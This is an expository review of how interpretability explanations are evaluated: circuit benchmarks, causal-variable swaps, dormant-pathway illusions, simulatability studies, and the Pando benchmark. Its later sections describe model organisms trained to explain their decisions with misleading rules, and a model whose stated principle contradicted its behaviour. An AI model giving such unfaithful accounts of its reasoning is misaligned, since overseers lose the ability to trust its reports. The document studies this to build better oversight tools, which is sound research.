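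$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections. The benchmark needs both measures because some components make the correct answer less likely. A circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model, which raises its CPR but worsens its CMD, because it describes the model's behaviour less accurately.

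Mueller and colleagues compare circuits made of different units by converting everything into connections. A component counts as all its outgoing connections, and one of its neurons counts as the corresponding fraction of them. This puts methods that select whole components at a disadvantage, since each component adds many connections to the total.

The best methods on this track were gradient attribution and mask optimisation, which learns which connections the model can do without. The best method overall improves on plain gradient attribution by averaging gradients over several steps between the two prompts. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder science questions, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. Measuring each connection's effect exactly, by patching it, was not always better than estimating it. Exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 on the sentence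 task but 0.49 for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used fewer examples for the slower method. The effects of patching connections one at a time may also be a poor predictor of the effect of patching many together.

The other track is for methods that find causal variables. A researcher submits a way of splitting up an activation and names the pieces that hold a given variable. The benchmark then computes the IIA, except on the sentence task, which has its own measure. In the addition task, for example, the variable is whether the model carries the one, as it must for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. If the researcher has found the right pieces, swapping them from the second sum into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

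This track also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark that tests whether a method can separate different facts about the same thing. If a researcher replaces the "country" pieces for Paris with those for Tokyo, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Half of the RAVEL prompts ask about the replaced attribute and half about another, so a replacement with no effect would score about 50%.

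The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B. Each cell has the average IIA over the model's layers, in per cent, followed by the best layer in brackets.

| What the method swaps | Multiple choice: position of the answer | Addition: carried one | RAVEL: country | RAVEL: continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 77 (91) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) | 75 (83) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) | 68 (80) |
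| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) | 62 (74) |
| Selected SAE features | 58 (65) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) | 64 (72) |
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) | 53 (62) |

DAS did best, which is not surprising because it is the only one of these methods that shapes its directions to fit the variable. The others only learn which units to select from a fixed set. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is more informative because the selection procedure is the same for both. SAE features did no better than neurons, and usually a little worse, even though people train SAEs to get better units than neurons. This result applies to variables that researchers specified in advance, and SAEs might still help people who don't know what to look for.

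The low scores for the carried one are hard to interpret. Llama reached 65% at its best layer, and Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's results as no better than chance. These models may add without carrying the one, or they may represent it along a curve that none of these methods can isolate. A failed swap can mean that the causal model is wrong, the alignment is wrong, or both, and we can't tell which from the score.

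### The BlackboxNLP shared task

Later in 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on the benchmark. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two for finding causal variables.

Combining several circuit-finding methods worked well. For GPT-2 on the sentence task, the best combination raised CPR to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the strongest attribution method in the original paper and 2.30 for exact patching. But the team that used it submitted results for only 3 of the 11 pairings of model and task. Another team dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data. This gave a CMD of 0.01 to 0.08 on eight of the nine pairings they entered, but 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, where plain gradient attribution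 had scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best overall, and that the best choice seems to depend on the measure.

The gains on causal variables were larger. The two entries added non-linear functions to DAS, and for Llama on RAVEL they raised the average IIA from 58% to 70% for country and from 75% to about 84% for continent. The entry that tried to locate the carried 1 in addition got 53%, no better than ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't contain, because the method may learn to compute it. They ask for more controls before anyone treats these gains as discoveries about Llama. Probes have the same weakness, so researchers test them on arbitrary labels.

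### Networks with a known circuit

None of these scores compares a circuit with the true one, because nobody knows the true circuit of Llama or GPT-2. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers with known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on programs that Tracr had compiled into transformers. Tracr's own networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new networks to run the same programs in the same way. The remaining transformer runs a simplified circuit for the "Mary and John" task.

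Their training procedure uses interchange interventions. It swaps activations in the network and the corresponding variables in the program, and penalises the network whenever the two outputs differ. In an earlier version of this procedure, the components meant to hold the variables behaved correctly, but components outside the circuit could still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping the outside components and penalising any effect. They trained their main networks until every test swap, inside or outside the circuit, gave the correct output.

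Because the true connections are known, researchers can score a method by how well it ranks them above the rest. On the 16 main networks, a method called ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, beat one that learns a mask over whole components ($p \approx 0.0004$). Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two. ACDC did not differ significantly from gradient attribution with averaged gradients. Plain gradient attribution did poorly, possibly because training the networks to perfection had left them with very small gradients.

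That last result casts doubt on the claim by Gupta and colleagues that the benchmark is a worst case, so a method that fails on it won't work on large models either. If the training procedure causes the failure, the method might still work on an ordinary network. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence, because each of its networks runs a single small algorithm and is too simple to test SAEs meaningfully.

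Mueller and colleagues used a network of this type as their benchmark's fifth model, which gives a rough check on their faithfulness measures. The method that did best overall on the language models found the known circuit with an AUROC of 0.71. Plain gradient attribution with average activations as replacements scored 0.78, although its CMD on the language models was usually much worse. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than random guessing. These results come from one small network, but they suggest that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without being the closest to its real mechanism.

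### Where the measures break

**The replacement activations.** The result of an ablation, like loss recovery, depends on what replaces the original activation. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the activations of components outside their known circuits had no effect when they used averages, but did when they used zeros. Either the circuits are slightly incomplete, or zeros push the network into states it never normally reaches. Many researchers already distrust zeros for the second reason.

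Activations from a counterfactual prompt avoid such abnormal states, at least when researchers replace one component at a time, but the choice of prompt then partly defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces Mary with a random name, the test covers how the model chooses Mary over that name, but not how it comes to produce her name in the first place. The choice also affects which methods do well. For GPT-2 on the sentence task, gradient attribution had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual replacements and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since their benchmark evaluates every circuit with counterfactual replacements, which favours methods that also use them.

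Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, as can the recovery scores for circuits. If a component suppresses the correct answer, ablating it improves performance, so its necessity is negative. In the shared task's results, the best attribution method from the original paper has a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma on the sentence task, so its circuits favoured the correct answer about three times as strongly as the full model did. The same method has a CMD of 0.04 on that task. The two scores must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 would give a CMD of at least 2.2. A method can therefore score very well on both measures without finding a single set of circuits that does well on both. Barez and colleagues cite a newer recovery score that stays between 0 and 1.

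**Dormant pathways.** A swap can also produce the right output through a route that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates this with a toy network that has three hidden neurons and outputs its input. The first neuron copies the input but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third copies the input and passes it on, so the network's output comes entirely from this neuron.

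Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The hidden neurons' activations are (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source. A researcher swaps only the component along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The difference between the runs, (4, 0, 4), has a component of (2, 2, 0) along this direction, so the base activations become (3, 2, 1). The second neuron is no longer zero, and its connection to the output has a weight of 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the source run's output, so the researcher might conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, even though the third neuron does so in every normal run.

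The paper proposes two checks. The first is to remove the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and repeat the swap. In this example, only the second neuron remains. It is zero in both runs, so swapping it does nothing, which shows that the original effect was an illusion. The second check is to measure how much the remaining part varies over ordinary inputs. If it hardly varies, it is probably dormant.

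The paper's main target was DAS, and in 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and several of the method's developers published a reply. They argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would consider intuitive and correct. They attributed the illusions found in real models to how the critics had trained and evaluated their directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, ask why swapping a direction that DAS has learned often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation, which contains that direction. They prove that if researchers split an activation into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of swapping each part add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way.

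The toy network is simple enough that the separate contributions add up exactly to the effect of swapping the whole activation, which changes the output by 4. The misleading direction contributes +4, the direction at right angles to it within the first two neurons contributes −4, and the third neuron contributes +4. The first two contributions always cancel in an ordinary run, so the dormant route affects the output only when a swap separates them.

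In real models the excess can be large. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on movie reviews, using the last activation before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review did, and across six small models the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective rewards DAS for moving the output as far as possible. When they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. This gives some support to the reply's claim that the training setup caused the problem, but it also supports the original warning, because that setup is standard.

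Deeper inside the network, DAS even found effects at places where swapping the whole activation had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect is not, by itself, better evidence, and they recommend also reporting the effect of the whole swap. IIA can hide the problem because it measures only which answer the model ranks highest. If swapping the whole activation already changes the answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

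### What a successful swap leaves open

If an explanation has a high IIA, the result doesn't depend on the type of ablation, and no dormant pathway is involved, then the explanation is shown to describe what happens inside the model on the kind of inputs the researchers used. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps, and stress that both kinds of faithfulness are relative to a particular distribution of data. An explanation of how Llama answers questions about the colour of a box may not apply if someone phrases the question differently.

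The benchmark also mostly uses inputs on which the model's behaviour is easy to predict without an explanation. It covers only model-task pairs where the model is at least 75% accurate, and for causal variables it drops every example that the model gets wrong. Anyone who knows that a model adds correctly can predict its answer to 17 + 25 without looking inside it. An explanation would be more valuable if it showed which sums the model will get wrong, but Mueller and colleagues mention failures only as a possible extension. Other researchers have since used causal variables to predict errors.

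Even a perfect IIA measures only how well the explanation predicts the model's outputs after researchers edit its activations, on pairs of inputs they chose. Testing whether the explanation helps people predict the model's responses to users' new prompts, without any edits, requires a separate experiment.

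## Scoring an explanation by the predictions it supports

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps predict a model's outputs by comparing the accuracy of predictions made with and without the explanation. They call this a simulatability test, because a model is simulatable to the extent that a person can predict its outputs. The predictor in the test may be a person or another language model.

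### The basic design

A simple version has four steps:

1. The researchers choose held-out inputs and record the model's outputs on them.
2. The predictor studies some examples of the model's behaviour and then predicts its outputs on the new inputs.
3. The same predictor, or a comparable one, does this again with the explanation added.
4. The researchers subtract the first accuracy from the second.

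Barez and colleagues call the difference explanation utility, and define it for human predictors:

$$U = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

If people predict 70% of a model's answers without an explanation and 78% with it, its utility is 8 percentage points.

An explanation's score depends heavily on how the test is designed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine four precautions. They tested people on inputs other than the ones explained, because many explanations give away the model's output. In the control condition, people saw the same examples without explanations, so any gain had to come from the explanations. They used equal numbers of inputs that the model got right and wrong, since otherwise people could predict an accurate model's outputs just by knowing the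 right answers. They also required a prediction on every input, so that an explanation couldn't score well by covering only a few cases.

Scoring an explanation by the predictions it supports is a form of the forward simulation that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts what the model will do after someone changes the input. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) argues for the counterfactual version because an explanation of the test input may already contain the answer. It also argues that a useful explanation should apply to inputs it wasn't written for, since people don't want to read a separate explanation for every input.

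### An explanation that is half right

Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has a steady income (A) and has never missed a payment (B). A and B are independent, and each is true of half the applicants, so the model approves a quarter of them. The table shows how often four simple rules correctly predict its decision on ordinary applicants and on a test set with equal numbers of approvals and refusals.

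| Rule the predictor follows | Ordinary applicants | Half approvals, half refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 75% | 50% |
| "Yes" if A | 75% | 83% |
| "Yes" if A or B | 50% | 67% |
| "Yes" if A and B | 100% | 100% |

Steady income (A) is a real cause of the decision. For any applicant who has never missed a payment, changing A changes the answer, and swapping the right activations inside the model would confirm this. But on ordinary applicants, the rule "yes if A" predicts no better than always guessing "no", so its utility is zero. The rule correctly identifies every approval, but it also wrongly predicts approval for applicants with a steady income and a missed payment, and these errors cancel out the gain.

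The same rule gains 25 points if the researchers compare it with a coin toss instead. "Always no" is the fairer baseline, because a predictor who has seen a few dozen decisions will notice that most are refusals. Researchers who don't show the predictor such examples first will overstate what their explanation adds.

Partial explanations can also look worthless when tested one at a time. Knowing only that A matters, or only that B matters, does not improve a predictor's score, but knowing both and how they combine raises it by 25 points. A team that tested each finding separately would discard both. The rule for combining them is essential, because a predictor who uses "yes if A or B" has the two correct causes but scores 25 points lower than one who ignores them. Many interpretability tools list important features without the rule that joins them, so the predictor has to guess it.

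Other ways of scoring can show the value of knowing A. In the balanced test set, "yes if A" beats a constant guess by 33 points. Asking for probabilities also shows the difference. Someone who knows only the approval rate should always say 25%, which gives an average squared error of 0.1875. Someone who also knows whether A holds can say 50% when it does and 0% when it doesn't, which cuts the error by a third, to 0.125. A utility of zero therefore shows only that the explanation didn't improve the predictor's yes-or-no guesses on those inputs. The explanation may still be true and contain information about the output.

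### Activations, interventions and outputs

When researchers call an explanation predictive, they may mean that it predicts when a component will be active, what changing that component will do, or what the model will output. Users and safety teams usually care most about the output, but activation is by far the easiest to score.

Someone could use a description of when a neuron activates to predict its activations well without knowing how it affects the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". The automated description of when the neuron activates does not include that name.

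The automated descriptions began with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 described each neuron from texts that activated it, then used only that description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of further texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

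Later scores are much higher than the 2023 work's average of 0.151. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about five cents each. Their method generates 25 candidate descriptions per neuron and keeps the one with the best score. On 100 neurons, the selected descriptions averaged 0.61 on fresh texts, compared with 0.55 for a human expert who could also revise descriptions to improve the score.

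The two projects studied different models with different texts, and Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to act as the predictor, so the scores do not show that neurons had become four times as predictable. When Choi and colleagues scored the same 100 neurons with a larger model that had only been given instructions, the score for their descriptions fell from 0.61 to 0.38 and the score for the expert's fell from 0.55 to 0.34, though theirs remained higher. They warn that a fine-tuned predictor may learn links between descriptions and activations that no person would make, and so favour descriptions that people find less clear.

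A similar worry applies to natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) still found, using several separate tests, that the descriptions became more informative during training.

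The interpretability company Goodfire has recently made stronger claims about neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. The 2023 project, which Cammarata started, had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different measures on different models, and Cammarata acknowledges that the newer one depends on what counts as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support the case with descriptions that they test in four ways, including simulation. High activation scores don't show whether an explanation tells someone more about the model's behaviour than they would learn by reading the prompt. A reply by the pseudonymous testingthewaters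 (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, proposes a harder test that would.

### High scores that fail other tests

The highest-scoring descriptions from 2023 did poorly even at predicting activations when tested on a fairer set of texts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 descriptions with scores of at least 0.8. For each one, they wrote sentences containing words that fit the description and collected other sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the words that fit a description activated its neuron (the precision), and only 50% of the activating words fit the description (the recall). A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday". Among these 300, the original scores did not predict which descriptions would do better (the correlation was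 −0.1).

The way researchers pick test texts explains much of the gap. The original score used five texts with very high activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about "2001", but the mistake will show only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.5%. The research group EleutherAI describes the same bias with a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A description that leaves out this condition can still get a high score.

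Huang and colleagues then tested the descriptions as causal claims. If certain neurons represent years, replacing their activations on "The year after 2023 is" with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They grouped neurons with similar descriptions, chose the ones with the highest scores, and swapped their activations in this way on several tasks. On most tasks, the chosen neurons had no more effect than random ones. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons the researchers had picked by measuring activations directly.

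Newer features have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seem to represent green. They are active on the same word of the question "What is the color of grass?", have similar example texts and promote similar words. Suppressing one of them changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changes nothing. The second feature concerns the codes web pages use for colours, and suppressing it does change the answer when the question asks for green's hex code.

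The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group affected the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5. Features are usually described by the texts that most activate them, and with only those texts Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Its score improved to 0.355 when it also saw which words each feature promotes and which later features it feeds into. Anthropic presents this as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample, but the experiment directly tests whether an explanation predicts the effect of an intervention.

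### Do explanations help people?

Studies that test whether explanations help people predict a model's behaviour come closest to measuring the purpose of an explanation, and most have found small gains or none. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students, collecting more than 2,100 predictions of two models' outputs. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000. The clearest success was LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input and lists the most influential features. It raised the students' accuracy on the census data by 11.25 percentage points from an average baseline of about 71%, but by only 1 point on the reviews. A method that shows the most similar stored example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. No other result was statistically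 significant.

With about four people per condition, the margins of error were around nine points either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Some of the gains may also have come from practice, because the students saw the learning examples a second time before they answered again. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones improved their accuracy on counterfactual questions. For example, they rated a combination of several explanations among the best, but it didn't clearly help them.

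*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) let participants edit the text while they were learning about a model and see how the prediction and the explanation changed. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, and the explanations made no difference. This held even for linear models, which add up a weight for each word and which many researchers consider interpretable without further tools.

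Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. After the volunteers also saw GPT-4's prose explanation of its original answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct answers out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

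The explanations made the volunteers much more confident but barely more accurate. Their comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also decided the follow-up question. In other cases, people relied on a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer, and some abandoned a correct prediction because of it. When the follow-up reversed an assumption in the original question, the volunteers were right only 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing.

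### Models that explain themselves

The evidence for such explanations is stronger when language models make the predictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make yes/no judgements about people, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and to explain each judgement. A second model then predicted the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in at most two details. They took these 7,000 cases from real datasets because invented changes often produce patients who make no medical sense. They averaged the results over five predictor models.

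An absolute gain is harder to achieve when the baseline is already high, so they also report the share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

The normalised simulatability gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% counts the same as a rise from 80% to 84% (a fifth of the errors in each case). Explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

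The gain could have come from general knowledge about heart disease that any competent explanation would contain. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from other models that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that other models lack. This advantage makes a model's own explanation a harder baseline for interpretability tools to beat.

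The researchers classed between 5% and 15% of the explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive straight on again. A good average gain is not very reassuring if the failures concern the most important decisions.

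### When the predictor already knows the answer

Using language models as predictors makes these experiments cheaper to run, but a capable predictor can often solve the task without any explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using an extended version of *ConSim* (2025), an earlier protocol for testing explanations with people or language models. The predictors had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, and the explanations included concepts from SAEs, LIME's word scores and written rationales. The classifier had misclassified half of the test inputs, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

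On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when given only the task and the class names, with none of the classifier's predictions. They must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Perhaps some of the inputs it got wrong are ambiguous enough to mislead the predictor and the classifier in the same way. Adding explanations improved the scores of three of the four predictors only slightly.

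The content of the explanations often made little difference. One classifier labelled short biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. An SAE's concept for "dentist" included words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while a cruder method's concept included "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Predictors averaged 71.2% with explanations from either method. On film reviews, they gave the correct label nearly every time, whatever else was in the prompt, and so learned almost nothing about where the classifier would make mistakes. Explicitly telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

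One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class 1", so the predictor has to learn what each label means. But then an explanation can score well just by revealing the real names. Poché and colleagues tested a fake explanation that only matched each label to its real class, and it beat every genuine concept method. They recommend including such a fake as a baseline, since a method that can't beat it may be getting its score the same way.

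The choice of predictor also affects how much an explanation seems to help. In the study by Hong and Roth, explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15, partly because the stronger model was often right without them. Both models could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from more guesses rather than better ones. Neither was a good substitute for a person, as the language model and the volunteers agreed on only about 60% of yes/no predictions. Of the four predictors that Poché and colleagues tested, only Llama-3.1-8B did worse with explanations. It was also worse at predicting the classifiers in general, so it may have been too weak to use the information.

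A measured gain therefore depends on the predictor and the inputs as well as the explanation. If the intended users are doctors, then doctors should make the predictions, and if a strong language model will do the monitoring, a gain for a weak one matters little. The inputs should include many that the predictor would probably get wrong without the explanation. In the classifier experiments, the clearest gains were in telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which was hard for both the classifier and the predictors.

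Poché and colleagues also recommend including more of the model's errors than would occur naturally. This makes useful explanations easier to detect, but it can overstate how much they help in everyday use. Suppose an explanation helps someone foresee 40% of a model's errors instead of 20%, and changes nothing else. Their prediction accuracy rises by 10 points on a test set where half the cases are errors, but by only 1 point in everyday use if the model errs on 5% of ordinary inputs.

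## Separating internal evidence from what the model will say

In the loan example, a predictor who knew that the model requires both a steady income (A) and a clean payment record (B) did 25 points better than one who always guessed "no". Suppose a tool extracts this rule from the model's activations. If we compared predictions made with and without the tool's output, we would credit the tool with all 25 points. But if the model also states the rule correctly whenever someone asks why it refused an applicant, the tool has added nothing, because anyone could have gained the same 25 points by asking.

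In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use the term "elicitation confounder" for the problem of crediting a white-box tool with information that questioning the model would have revealed. This is a serious problem for safety research, because people want to look inside a model mainly when they can't rely on what it says about itself. If a model organism reveals its secret when asked, a tool's success on it is weak evidence that the tool would work in those cases.

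### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of a model's yes-or-no answers:

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $D$ is the set of example inputs and outputs that the predictor has seen, $V$ is the explanation the model gives when asked, and $W$ is the tool's output. $X$ is a new input and $Y$ is the model's answer to it. $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has $X$ and the information in brackets. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.

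The left side holds because a predictor can always ignore $W$. For the right side, let $p$ be the probability of "yes" for someone who has $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $q$ the probability for someone who also has $W$. The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability $\frac12 + |p-\frac12|$ without the tool and $\frac12 + |q-\frac12|$ with it. The average gain is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|q-\tfrac12| - |p-\tfrac12|\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,|q-p| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac12 \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac12 I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}$$

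The second step uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the gap between two probabilities in terms of their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The last step holds because an average of square roots can't exceed the square root of the average, and the average divergence equals the mutual information.

If the tool provides 0.01 nats of information beyond the examples and the model's own explanation, it can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 7.1 percentage points. With 0.001 nats, the limit is 2.2 points. If the tool only repeats the model's explanation, it adds no information and cannot raise the best possible accuracy.

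A large amount of information doesn't guarantee a gain. For a predictor who knows only the loan model's approval rate, learning that a steady income is necessary for approval provides 0.22 nats of information. The bound allows a gain of 33 points, but the actual gain is zero, as in the last section.

The bound also applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor, such as a language model, may overlook patterns in the examples. A tool that points out those patterns can raise the predictor's accuracy without adding any new information. So even a fair comparison can't prove by itself that a tool found information that wasn't in the examples.

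### How Pando works

Researchers can't calculate the mutual information for an ordinary model, but they can control its statements about itself. Zhong and colleagues did this in Pando, a benchmark of 720 model organisms. Each is a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, fine-tuned to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. The questions are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten fields, such as a car's brand, colour and price. Five fields have two possible values each, and five are numbers.

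The hidden rule is a randomly generated decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 1 makes a single test, such as whether the car gets at most 32 miles per gallon. A tree of depth 3 tests three fields before it reaches an answer, and the order and thresholds can differ between branches. Between 40% and 60% of each tree's outcomes are "yes", so always giving the same answer works badly.

Zhong and colleagues put the rules in the models' weights because a tool could simply have read a rule out of the prompt. They trained each model on 100,000 examples written in about 1,000 different phrasings, then tested it with a phrasing it had not seen. They kept only models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time. They also trained the models to explain themselves in one of three ways:

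- **Faithful:** after its answer, the model gives the fields and conditions that decided it.
- **No explanation:** the model learns only to answer yes or no.
- **Misleading:** the model gives the right answer for its rule, but explains it with a second rule that uses entirely different fields.

For example, one policy model might report a violation when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A misleading version would make the same decisions but attribute them to the user's authorisation, the user's trust score and the complexity of the request. There are 20 models for each combination of topic, depth and type of explanation.

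To test a tool, the researchers draw 100 inputs for a model and show GPT-5.1 the model's answers to ten of them, chosen at random. GPT-5.1 proposes a rule behind those answers, and GPT-4.1 applies it to the other 90 inputs. The baseline uses only the ten examples, and each alternative adds one source of information about them. One such source is the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtain by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue for ten tokens.

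The gradient tool applies gradient attribution to the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then sums the results over each field's tokens. Relevance patching (RelP) produces similar attribution scores but uses modified rules to pass them back through the network.

### What helped

The table gives the average accuracy in per cent over 240 models in each condition, with 90% margins of error of about two points. The last column is a score for naming the right fields.

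| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading | Right fields, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |

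When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked better than any tool. When their explanations were misleading, asking them led to slightly worse predictions than using the examples alone, and GPT-5.1 named the false fields more often than chance. RelP beat the examples alone by about four to six points in all three conditions. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing never beat them by more than half a point.

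*Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* reports that even the models with no training in explanation sometimes revealed something relevant when asked. This may be why asking helped a little in that condition, and it shows how hard it is to build a model that reveals nothing.

The F1 score for naming the right fields combines the share of named fields that are in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that GPT-5.1 named. Where the models gave no explanation, RelP raised this score by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. The predictor also needs to know the thresholds and how the tests combine. A tree of depth 4 uses four fields but has 15 tests, and ten random examples can't determine all of them.

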